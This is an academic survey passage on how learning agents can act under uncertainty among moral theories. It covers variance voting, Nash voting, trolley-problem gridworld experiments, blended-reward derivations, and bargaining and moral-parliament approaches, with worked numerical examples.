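Variance voting replaces tactical votes with votes calculated from each theory's actual preferences. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total score that theory $i$ would give, on average, if the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ and then followed its own policy. Adding a constant to these values, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the theory's preferences unchanged. A sincere vote can therefore have the form

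$$V_i(s,a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \beta_i(s)}{\alpha_i}.$$

Ecoffet and Lehman ask which $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ a Nash voter would choose if its votes had to take this form and cost their squares. Because $\beta_i(s)$ changes every action's vote equally, it cannot affect the outcome, so the voter chooses the cheapest value, which is the average $\mu_i(s)$ of $Q_i$ over the actions in that state. It then makes $\alpha_i$ as small as its budget allows, because a smaller $\alpha_i$ makes all its votes larger. With a suitable budget, this gives $\alpha_i = \sigma_i$, where

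$$\sigma_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{a}\big(Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)\big)^2\right].$$

Here $k$ is the number of actions, and the average runs over the states the agent encounters. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i \frac{C_i}{\sigma_i}\,\big(Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)\big).$$

In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero when a theory is always indifferent. The derivation assumes that the agent visits the same sequence of states however the vote goes, which is rarely true of an agent that affects its surroundings. The rule still makes sense without the derivation because it gives every theory's preferences the same typical spread, so multiplying a theory's scores by ten has no effect.

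Variance voting meets the Pareto condition, because an action that is better according to one theory and no worse according to the rest always gets more votes. Arrow's theorem then implies that variance voting sometimes violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The learning algorithm, Variance-SARSA, works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, it draws the credences at random.
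2. At each step, the agent takes the action that wins the variance vote, or occasionally a random action. The random actions become rarer during training and eventually stop.
3. Once the agent has chosen its next action $a'$ in the new state $s'$, the algorithm moves each $Q_i(s,a)$ towards $W_i(s,a,s') + \gamma_i Q_i(s',a')$, where $W_i$ is the score theory $i$ gives to the step and $\gamma_i$ is its discount factor.
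4. It also moves its estimate of each $\sigma_i^2$ towards the variance of $Q_i$ across the actions in the current state.

The networks receive the credences as an input, so a designer who changes their mind about a theory can enter a new credence without retraining the agent.

### Overestimating future control

Ordinary Q-learning would use a different target in the third step:

$$W_i(s,a,s') + \gamma_i \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a').$$

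This assumes that the next action will be the one that theory $i$ ranks highest. An agent with one reward can assume this because it will choose the best action for that reward. When several theories vote, the assumption can fail because any of them may lose the next vote.

Ecoffet and Lehman use the guard game, one of four games based on the trolley problem, to demonstrate the problem. In these games, the agent walks around a grid and can intervene as the trolley moves one square to the right at each step towards $X$ people on the track. In the guard game, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but must first lie to the guard who protects him. The lie doesn't matter under the utilitarian theory, but under the deontological theory it is wrong, though far less wrong than pushing the man.

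To see what goes wrong, suppose five people are on the track. The utilitarian score is −1 if the agent pushes the man and −5 if it doesn't. The deontological score is −0.5 for lying and another −4 for pushing. For simplicity, assume the two scales are already adjusted and the credences are 0.45 for utilitarianism and 0.55 for deontology.

Once the agent has lied, pushing gets $0.45 \times 4 = 1.8$ utilitarian votes for it and $0.55 \times 4 = 2.2$ deontological votes against it. The agent won't push, so the lie was pointless. But Q-learning calculates the utilitarian estimate as if a push will follow the lie, which gives 1.8 votes for lying. It calculates the deontological estimate as if no push will follow, which gives only $0.55 \times 0.5 = 0.275$ votes against. The agent therefore lies to the guard and then doesn't push the man, which is worse than doing nothing according to deontology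 and no better according to utilitarianism. Variance-SARSA bases both estimates on what the agent will actually do next. Lying then has no utilitarian benefit and still gets 0.275 votes against it, so the agent doesn't lie.

In the experiment, the agent trained with Q-learning often told the pointless lie. Agents trained with Variance-SARSA or Nash voting rarely did, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute those rare lies to unstable training. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars found the same contrast in 2003 for a program that adds up the values reported by several learners. The program finds the best overall policy if each learner uses Sarsa, but may not if they use Q-learning.

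### Sensitivity to stakes

The classic game has no guard or large man. If the agent stands on a switch when the trolley reaches the fork, the trolley hits one bystander instead of the $X$ people ahead. The scores are:

| | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | $-X$ |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

Ecoffet and Lehman trained each agent for 10 million steps, drawing the number of people on the track, $X$, at random between 1 and 10. They then recorded what the agent did at each combination of 300 credences and 300 values of $X$. They wanted the agent to switch at a lower credence in utilitarianism when $X$ was higher.

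Nash voting failed this test because the theory with the higher credence won whatever the value of $X$. With only one decision to make, neither theory gains by saving votes, so each uses its whole budget even if the outcome hardly matters to it. An agent with 51% credence in utilitarianism would switch to save a small fraction of a person on balance, but at 49% it would let ten people be hit.

The result improved when an episode contained two trolley problems and the voters didn't know the second $X$ in advance. When few people were on the first track, the voters had reason to save their budget for the second problem. The first decision then depended partly on the stakes, although training was unstable and the boundary between switching and doing nothing was irregular.

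Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes even with one trolley problem per episode. A simplified version shows why. Suppose the agent makes one choice, and $X$ is 2 or 10 with equal probability. The utilitarian values differ by 1 when $X$ is 2 and by 9 when it is 10. With two actions, the variance in each state is the square of half the difference, so

$$\sigma_U = \sqrt{\frac{0.5^2 + 4.5^2}{2}} \approx 3.20, \qquad \sigma_D = 0.5.$$

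If $C$ is the credence in utilitarianism, the agent switches when

$$C\,\frac{X-1}{3.20} > (1-C)\,\frac{1}{0.5}.$$

It therefore needs a utilitarian credence above 0.865 when $X$ is 2, but only above 0.416 when $X$ is 10.

But this sensitivity depends on the other situations the agent faces. If $X$ is always 10, $\sigma_U$ is 4.5 and the threshold is exactly 0.5. If $X$ is always 2, $\sigma_U$ is 0.5 and the threshold is again 0.5, as it would be if there were always a million people on the track. Variance voting accounts for one decision mattering more than another according to the same theory, but not for every decision mattering a great deal.

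The effect could be large for a robot with an ordinary job. Suppose one decision in a hundred is a trolley problem with $X = 10$, and the other 99 are minor questions of duty that make no difference under utilitarianism, each with the same deontological difference of 1. Then $\sigma_U$ falls to 0.45 while $\sigma_D$ stays at 0.5, so the agent will switch once its credence in utilitarianism is just over 9%. That seems reasonable if the budget should cover everything the robot does, since none of utilitarianism's influence goes to the 99 minor questions. A deontologist might object that being strict about small duties shouldn't weaken the ban on harming a bystander.

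### Compromise

In the double game, the agent can do nothing, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or push a large man onto the main track.

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | $-X$ |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When many people are on the main track, switching is an obvious compromise because it is nearly as good as pushing by utilitarian standards and much less bad by deontological ones. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never selected it, because the voter whose theory had more credence could always secure the option that theory ranked highest.

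To test whether tactical voting was responsible, Ecoffet and Lehman retrained the voters without revealing which theory the opponent followed. It could be utilitarianism, deontology or an invented theory that rated switching worse than pushing. Voters could no longer tailor their votes to a known opponent, and the agent sometimes compromised in tests of utilitarianism against deontology. These runs were also unstable, so they support the explanation but do not provide a reliable method.

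Under variance voting, the agent chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close, and more often as $X$ grew. The formula gives the same pattern if we treat the game as a single choice with a fixed $X$. With three people on the main track, the agent switches if its utilitarian credence is between 0.32 and 0.59. With ten, the range is 0.23 to 0.88.

### An option nobody wants

The doomsday game adds one action to the classic game, and both theories rank it last.

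| | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | $-X$ | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

The agent never chose doomsday under either voting method. Under Nash voting, it made the same decisions as in the classic game, presumably because a voter gains nothing by spending its budget against an option that has no supporters. Under variance voting, it in many cases did nothing where it would previously have switched.

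Suppose $X$ is always 10. Without doomsday, the standard deviations are 4.5 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology, and the agent switches if its utilitarian credence is above 0.5. With doomsday, they are about 138.9 and 4.50, so the agent switches if

$$C\,\frac{9}{138.9} > (1-C)\,\frac{1}{4.50},$$

which requires a credence above about 0.774. The extra option multiplies the utilitarian standard deviation by 31 and the deontological one by only 9. Sincere votes have to show how bad doomsday is, and this leaves less of the utilitarian vote for the choice between 1 and 10 people.

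The threshold could also shift the other way, falling to about 0.03 if the deontological score for doomsday were −1,000 instead of −10. The agent's decision about the switch would then depend mainly on how low the scores are under each theory for an action the agent will never take. Real robots can do many terrible things at any moment, and the designer has to decide which of them to include in the list of actions.

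Deleting any option that every theory ranks last would solve this case. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that favours doomsday would bring the option back, even if the agent had very little credence in that theory. They suggest calculating the variance only over actions that the agent actually takes, but leave this to future work.

| Game | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
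| Classic | Ignores the stakes | Responds to the stakes |
| Double | Never compromises | Compromises when credences are close |
| Guard | Rarely tells the pointless lie | Rarely tells the pointless lie |
| Doomsday | Unaffected by the extra option | Switches less often |

Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend one method over the other, and they expect the right choice to depend on the theories and the setting. Their results come from one training run for each version of each experiment. When a run didn't settle, they printed the plot that looked to them closest to an equilibrium. These limitations matter little for variance voting, where the formula predicts the main results, but they matter more for Nash voting with two trolley problems or an unknown opponent, where nobody has derived the equilibrium. When an episode contained two double trolley problems, Nash voting never settled, and an equilibrium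 may not exist.

### The blended reward inside variance voting

Variance voting assumes that the theories' scores have no common scale, but once training has settled, the agent behaves as if they did.

Suppose the standard deviations have stopped changing, and let $w_i = C_i/\sigma_i$. The average $\mu_i(s)$ is the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison and the policy becomes

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i Q_i(s,a).$$

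If all the theories share a discount factor $\gamma$, each theory's values satisfy

$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[W_i(s,a,s') + \gamma\, Q_i(s',\pi(s'))\big].$$

Multiply each of these equations by $w_i$ and add them up. Writing $Q_{\mathbf{w}}$ for $\sum_i w_i Q_i$ and $R_{\mathbf{w}}$ for $\sum_i w_i W_i$ gives

$$Q_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a,s') + \gamma\, Q_{\mathbf{w}}(s',\pi(s'))\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\mathbf{w}}(s',a')\Big].$$

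The second step holds because $\pi$ always picks the action with the highest $Q_{\mathbf{w}}$. The result is the Bellman optimality equation, which the values of an optimal policy must satisfy. In a finite environment with $\gamma$ below 1, it has only one solution. The policy is therefore optimal for the blended reward $R_{\mathbf{w}}$, in which each theory's weight is its credence divided by its standard deviation. (Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments use $\gamma = 1$, where the argument also works as long as every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.)

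So in any one environment where variance voting settles, fixed weights can produce the same behaviour. The method adds a way to choose those weights, but weights chosen for one environment may not suit another. The table shows this for an agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism. The middle column gives the ratio of the two weights, which is the net number of people the agent must save to outweigh the deontological objection to switching.

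| What the agent faces | People it must save | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ is always 2 | 0.67 | Switch |
| $X$ is 2 or 10 | 4.27 | Switch only when $X$ is 10 |
| $X$ is always 10 | 6 | Switch |
| $X$ is always 10, with doomsday | 20.6 | Do nothing |

Ethical embedding also needs a new weight in each environment, but only to enforce the same moral requirement. Here the moral verdict changes. With two people on the track, the agent switches if that is the only problem it ever meets, but does nothing if it also meets problems with ten people. This happens even though what each theory implies about the two-person case, and what the designer thinks of it, stay the same.

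The agent still learns a separate $Q_i$ for each theory, so someone inspecting it can see which theory opposed an action and how strongly. The blended total alone wouldn't show this.

Variance voting doesn't always settle on a policy, because the weights and the policy depend on each other. Ecoffet and Lehman construct an example with two theories of equal credence. At the first step, each theory prefers a different action by 100 points. Whichever action the agent takes, the theory that preferred it has more at stake in the next state. That theory's variance rises to 1,300, compared with 1,252 for the other, so it loses the next vote. The agent then switches to the other action, and the same thing happens to the other theory.

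Choosing each action half the time would balance the two variances. At that point the weights are equal and both actions have the same blended value, so the agent has no reason to keep the mixture at one half. The care-home robot had the same problem with its coin toss. Ecoffet and Lehman outline another algorithm, Variance-PG, which can learn random policies, and they conjecture that it would always converge.

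### Where the derivation fails

The derivation requires each theory's votes to be a fixed multiple of its values, plus a constant that is the same for every action. It doesn't apply to Nash voting, because Nash voters choose the size of their votes strategically. Suppose an episode contains two identical trolley problems, each with ten people on the track. The utilitarian voter might win the first by using its whole budget, and the deontological voter then wins the second if it has any budget left. The agent switches in the first problem and does nothing in the second. No fixed weights on the theories' scores could produce both decisions, unless the two options tied.

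Nash voting sometimes gives the same result as a blended reward, but this is not guaranteed. In the classic game, the agent behaves as if the theory with more credence had all the weight. A policy that is optimal for a blended reward with positive weights is always Pareto-efficient, because any change that improved the outcome under one theory without worsening it under the others would raise the weighted total. Under Nash voting, competing voters can reach an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another available outcome. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting therefore violates the Pareto condition, but they haven't proved it.

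Unequal discount factors also break the derivation, because there is no single $\gamma$ to take outside the sum. Moral theories might well discount differently. One could give future people the same importance as present people, while another emphasizes immediate duties more. Ecoffet and Lehman's algorithm allows a different $\gamma_i$ for each theory, but they set every $\gamma_i$ to 1 in all their experiments.

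*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which an agent either plays or works each day. Playing earns 0.5 on one objective, with a discount factor of 0.5. Working earns 0.3 on the other, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent adds up the two discounted totals, playing for ever is worth 1, working for ever is worth 3, and playing today and then working for ever is worth 3.2. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same comparison and plays again, so it ends up playing for ever, which is the worst of the three plans.

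Variance voting can get stuck in the same way. The two objectives can be treated as theories, with a credence of 0.6 in the one that values play. If the agent always plays, the standard deviations are 0.25 for play and 0.15 for work, so the weights are $0.6/0.25 = 2.4$ and $0.4/0.15 \approx 2.67$. Playing wins today's vote by 1.2 to 0.8, so always playing is a stable policy. Yet with the same weights and each theory's own discount factor, always playing is worth 2.4 and always working is worth 8. A single reward for playing would produce this behaviour, but it wouldn't represent the weighted sum of the two theories' values.

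Pitis proves that the problem is general. Under conditions similar to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and a requirement that today's plans for tomorrow match tomorrow's preferences, no Markov reward over the original states can combine every set of objectives with different discount factors. If the discount factors are equal, a Markov reward can combine them. Otherwise the agent needs extra memory, with one additional parameter per objective. In the example, an agent that remembered having played yesterday could start work today.

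### Ranks, and credences that depend on the action

There doesn't appear to be a published replication of the trolley experiments, but later work explores other ways for an agent to act on several theories. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) gives theories ranks instead of credences. In its example, stealing some insulin is the best plan by utilitarian standards, while waiting is better under an absolutist theory. The planner gives priority to the higher-ranked theory. If the two rank equally, it compares how defensible each plan would look in hindsight, using arguments that can defeat one another. This avoids putting the theories' scores on a common scale, but a theory that ranks even slightly lower can only break ties.

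In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) keep the credences but let them vary between actions. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. One room contains scarce insulin and the other an unconscious patient, and the robot can save only one. Whether the insulin would save many lives depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot has neither the time nor the computing power to predict well. They argue that the robot should therefore put less credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates saving the insulin than when it evaluates saving the patient.

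They prove that a broad class of methods, including maximising expected choice-worthiness, then violates even a weak form of the Pareto condition. Suppose the scores and credences are as follows:

| | Save the insulin | Save the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | 10 | 8 |
| Deontological score | 2 | 1 |
| Credence in utilitarianism | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Both theories favour the insulin, but the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil see this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined in different proportions. They conclude that the violation isn't necessarily a fault and that it shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

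The result in this example also depends on the fact that utilitarian scores happen to be higher than deontological ones, so reducing the credence in utilitarianism lowers the total for the insulin. If we subtract 9 from both utilitarian scores, the theory's preferences stay the same, but the totals become 1.9 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, and the robot saves the insulin. That change wouldn't affect variance voting, which subtracts each theory's average before the vote. When credences vary between actions, the designer needs to justify each theory's zero point as well as its units.

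## Bargaining and the moral parliament

In Nash voting, voters compete over each decision and can't make deals, so it isn't a form of bargaining despite its name. Bargaining lets each side give way where it has little at stake in exchange for influence where it has a lot. Moral theories can't negotiate themselves, so each has an imaginary representative who cares only about that theory's scores. The agent then does whatever the representatives would agree on.

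### A trade over two decisions

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine that Jenny faces two unrelated decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can donate a million dollars to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. Each pair below gives the utilitarian score and then the common-sense score.

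| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

The donation makes a difference of 19 points to the utilitarian representative, and the killing makes a difference of only 1. For the common-sense representative, these numbers are reversed. If a coin toss settles each decision, both representatives average 0 points. If each concedes the decision worth only 1 point to them, Jenny reduces extinction risk and lets the two people die, and both representatives get 9 points.

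A weighted sum picks the same combination unless one theory has more than 19 times the weight of the other. But choosing those weights requires deciding how a utilitarian point compares with a common-sense one. The representatives can trade without making that comparison, just as a buyer and a seller can agree on a price without comparing how happy it makes them.

### The Nash bargaining solution

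The mathematician John Nash published the standard formula for such agreements in 1950. Let $u_i(x)$ be theory $i$'s score for outcome $x$, and let $p_i$ be the agent's credence in the theory. The disagreement point, with scores $d_i$, is the outcome each party gets if they reach no agreement. Among the outcomes that are at least as good as the disagreement point for everyone, the solution maximises

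$$\prod_i \big(u_i(x) - d_i\big)^{p_i}.$$

Nash's original formula had no exponents. As Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) explain in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, it is the only solution that meets four conditions:

- Rescaling one party's scores doesn't change the outcome.
- The outcome is Pareto-efficient.
- Parties in identical positions get identical scores.
- Irrelevant alternatives don't affect the outcome.

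Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add the credences as exponents so that a more credible theory has more influence.

Suppose two equally credible theories give three options the scores (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), the same numbers as the care-home robot's three plans. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), each extreme option has a product of 0, because one theory's gain is 0. The middle option has a product of $\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 4$, so it wins.

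If the agent may also choose by lottery, it can take the first option with probability $q$ and the last with probability $1-q$. The product is then $\sqrt{10q \times 10(1-q)}$, which is highest at $q = 0.5$, so the solution becomes (5, 5), with a product of 5. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the solution would be (6, 4).

Multiplying the first theory's scores by 100 multiplies every product by 10, so both results stay the same. The disagreement point can matter more. If disagreement means drawing a theory at random and following it, the disagreement point is (5, 5). Every available outcome totals at most 10 points, so no bargain can give one representative more than the draw does without giving the other less.

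Without lotteries, the bargain can therefore select an option that no weighted sum ranks first. With lotteries, some weights always put the bargain at least joint first, as long as it leaves every party better off than disagreement. If $x^{*}$ is the agreed outcome, these weights are

$$w_i = \frac{p_i}{u_i(x^{*}) - d_i}.$$

In Jenny's case, the weights are equal and select her trade. The weights for (5, 5) are also equal, but, as in the care home, they give the agent no reason to toss the coin. In both cases, the designer has to work out the bargain before calculating the weights.

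### What happens without an agreement

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points without settling on one: each theory gets its lowest available score, the agent draws a theory at random, or the agent does nothing. Another of their examples shows how much the choice of disagreement point matters. A philanthropist with four applications to consider is torn between a utilitarian theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

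| Proposal | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that harms humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the credences are equal and the disagreement point is set at the lowest scores among the first three proposals, (10, 0). Eradicating the disease then wins, with gains of 5 and 9. Including the rat experiment moves the disagreement point to (−50, 0). Cash transfers now give gains of 60 and 10, with a product of 600, while eradicating the disease gives 65 and 9, with a product of 585. The philanthropist switches to cash because of an application that was never a serious contender. The ratio of the weights that support the bargain falls from 1.8 to about 0.17.

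Doomsday had a similar effect on variance voting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose calculating the disagreement point from Pareto-efficient options only, but they point out that variance-based methods can use the same remedy.

Kaczmarek and colleagues base their disagreement point on property rights. Each representative gets a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in its theory. The representatives can spend their shares separately or make a deal. Suppose a donor has equal credence in a theory that favours creating happy people and one that considers creating anyone a grave wrong. One representative would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both would rather pay for mosquito nets. In the model, spending separately is worth 0 to each side and the nets are worth 3, so the donor buys nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues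 compare this to moral trade, the philosopher Toby Ord's term for mutually beneficial deals between people with different moral views.

When the agent can't divide its resources, each representative gets a lottery ticket instead, with a chance of deciding equal to the theory's credence. Suppose 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and both shafts are flooding. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the others. If the agent does nothing, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. One theory values the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. A fair draw between blocking one shaft and blocking the other averages 15 points by the first theory and 7.5 by the second. Doing nothing scores 18 and 9, so both representatives agree to it. (Kaczmarek and colleagues' table gives 16 and 8, which doesn't match the number of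 survivors, but the agreement is the same.)

Using a random draw as the fallback can also penalise a theory for being risk-averse. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If both theories are risk-neutral, the bargain divides the money 60–40. Suppose instead that the first theory's score is the square root of the fraction spent on health. Its representative then values the draw at 0.6, the same as a guaranteed 36% of the money, and will make concessions to avoid it, so the formula gives health only about 50%. Under the property-rights approach, the fallback is the 60–40 split, which neither side can improve for itself without hurting the other.

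### One decision or many

Bargaining over a single decision leaves little to trade. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves considers somebody with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. If the fallback is a random draw, the bargaining solution is to eat meat with 90% probability, however serious the wrong would be. Somebody maximising expected choice-worthiness would probably not eat it.

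The verdict in Jenny's case likewise depends on whether the representatives consider her decisions separately or together. She kills somebody with a probability of one half if they consider the decisions separately, but kills nobody if they consider them together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Bargaining over every decision in a lifetime at once would be impractical, and they think any smaller grouping would be arbitrary. Maximising expected choice-worthiness doesn't have this problem when the exchange rate between the theories' scores is fixed and the theories agree that the decisions are separable.

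Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be the plans the agent can decide on now. Jenny can easily consider four combinations, so she should make the trade. This limit is sensible for a person but less stable for a machine. A robot with a faster processor could link more decisions together, and might reach a different verdict about the same killing. In reinforcement learning, the episode could set the limit instead, since a policy covers every decision in an episode and the representatives could bargain over whole value vectors. But designers often choose the length of an episode for reasons unrelated to morality.

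Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that the Nash solution supports compromise for the right reason. Suppose a donor is torn between poverty relief and animal welfare, and each extra dollar does as much good as the last. Maximising expected choice-worthiness means giving everything to one cause unless the two tie, while the Nash solution can support a split. But under the Nash solution, a weighted coin toss that gives the whole sum to one cause is just as good as the split. Most people who want to split their donations would probably object to that.

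The Nash product of average scores can be higher for a mixture of two equally good options than for either option alone. This violates the independence condition in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, so in general no Markov reward can represent a ranking by the Nash product.

Some evidence suggests that people like such compromises. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked participants to choose the best compromise among three health proposals that affected three groups differently. When one proposal had the highest sum and another had the highest Nash product, people strongly preferred the second. Such cases were uncommon, making up 162 of 19,657 scenarios whose outcomes were limited to 1, 51 and 101, and about 17% of those with outcomes drawn from the whole range between 1 and 101. The parties were groups of people whose benefits were measured in the same units,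 so the study doesn't show that people want moral theories to bargain.

If a theory is indifferent between all options, its gain is always zero. The product is then zero for every option, so the formula cannot distinguish between them, even if the credence in that theory is small. A designer could leave such a theory out of the product, since its representative has no preference to defend.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choice-worthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they conclude that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

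### A parliament of delegates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally uncertain person should imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. He developed the idea with Ord, and Newberry and Ord (2021) set it out in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. The delegates negotiate before they vote, and can trade votes on different motions, propose new options or agree to support a compromise.

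Newberry and Ord favour proportional-chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, over majority voting. Under majority voting, a party with 51 of 100 delegates can ignore the other 49. Suppose each party values its own favourite option at 10, the other party's favourite at 0, and a compromise at 7. With proportional chances, the majority expects 5.1 points without a deal and the minority expects 4.9, so both prefer the compromise.

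A real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost everyone opposes. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would notice this deception, but the delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they believe in the lottery.

According to Newberry and Ord, this approach finds compromises that maximising expected choice-worthiness tends to miss, but the advantage is smaller than it appears. If the compromise were worth 4 to each side, it would not have the highest weighted sum under any weights, but the delegates would also reject it, since they expect about 5 from the lottery. If it were worth 7, it would have the highest weighted sum whenever each theory had between 30% and 70% of the total weight.

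Their main example is a dinner order. Kira can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, and would enjoy them in that order. Her 100 delegates are divided as follows:

| View | Delegates | Permissible meals |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40 | Pork pie |
| Pigs count, but clams don't | 30 | Linguine |
| All animals count | 10 | Curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20 | Linguine or curry |

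Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because nobody strongly objects to it. But the curry is the worst meal for the 40 human-welfare delegates, who expect at least a 40% chance of pork pie if they refuse to negotiate. They would accept the curry only in return for a concession on another decision.

The hidden change of rules can also backfire. The delegates believe a lottery will decide, and in a lottery pork pie has a 40% chance however its 60 opponents divide their votes, so the opponents have no reason to unite. If 30 of them vote for linguine and 30 for curry, pork pie wins with 40 votes, although 60% of the delegates consider it impermissible. A run-off between the two leading options would prevent that.

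Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the parliament's preferences can also be cyclic. Suppose three equally credible theories rank three options A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. In pairwise votes, different two-thirds majorities of the delegates prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. An agent that decides each pair separately can make a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series. Considering all the decisions together avoids this, but again requires the impractical lifetime bargain.

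### Threats, duplicates and fanatics

A delegate that can influence others by offering its vote can also threaten to use that vote for something terrible. Suppose 1 delegate in 100 threatens to vote for a disaster in which the others would lose 1,000 points. The others believe this vote creates a 1% risk of the disaster, so they would sacrifice up to 10 points to prevent that vote. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, quotes Bostrom's reply that the imaginary delegates should not engage in blackmail. He admitted that he had not fully specified this rule.

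One way to remove the incentive to bluff is to fix the disagreement point in advance, so that each representative's fallback is the outcome their theory really ranks first. This doesn't help when a theory really does rank a disastrous outcome first, because its representative can still ask for concessions in exchange for giving that outcome up.

Duplicated theories, like the two kinds of deontology in the voting example, are easier to deal with. They gain no extra power when credences are used as exponents, because $x^{0.25} \times x^{0.25} = x^{0.5}$. Newberry and Ord's parliament also prevents duplicates from gaining power, since the total number of delegates stays the same. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original formula without the exponents, which doesn't protect against duplicates. If two theories share 12 points of gain, each gets 6, but if one of them is counted as two theories,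 it gets 8 and the other gets 4.

Fanaticism is the problem that a theory with a tiny credence can dominate a decision by assigning enormous stakes to it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example is a woman who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. There are about $10^{19}$ insects, so devoting her life to helping them may still maximise expected choice-worthiness. Bargaining offers some protection, because multiplying a theory's scores by a trillion doesn't change the Nash solution.

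This protection also depends on the disagreement point. Suppose theory 1 favours option $a$ and theory 2 favours option $b$. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the solution is $b$, with no chance of $a$, if

$$\frac{p_2}{p_1} > \frac{u_1(a)-u_1(b)}{u_1(b)-d_1} \times \frac{u_2(b)-d_2}{u_2(b)-u_2(a)}.$$

Suppose each theory scores its favourite option at 10 and the other at 0, and theory 2 has a credence of 1%. If disagreement is worth −2,000 to theory 1 and 0 to theory 2, the right-hand side is 0.005 and the left-hand side is about 0.0101. The agent is then certain to choose theory 2's favourite, $b$, because theory 1's representative has so much to lose if the talks fail. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the agent would choose $b$ with a probability of only 1%.

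Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether fanaticism is a fault. Newberry and Ord note that a method that avoids fanaticism must either accept inconsistent choices like those between A, B and C, or refuse some small risks even when the possible gains are arbitrarily large.

### Bargaining in learning agents

A limited search found no learning agent whose bargaining parties are moral theories. The closest match is Nash voting in *Reinforcement Learning under Moral Uncertainty*. Other researchers have used the Nash product to treat people fairly.

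In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Fan, Peng and colleagues discuss a delivery company whose agent increases total deliveries by neglecting some locations. Raising the rewards for those locations only makes the agent neglect others. Fan, Peng and colleagues replace the weighted sum of rewards with Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the users' total rewards. Maximizing Nash welfare matches the Nash bargaining solution with equal exponents and a disagreement point of zero.

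Fan and colleagues apply the formula to each episode's totals and then average the results, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt average each theory's scores before applying it. Fan and colleagues' agent therefore prefers (4, 4) to a coin toss between the extremes, as the care-home agent did when its designer maximised the lower entry within each day.

This also makes the best policy harder to compute. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the best policy, even in a small environment without chance events. If an agent hands out indivisible items one at a time, finding the best policy means finding the fairest way to divide them, which is known to be hard. Maximising the welfare of average rewards is easier, and efficient methods exist for small environments.

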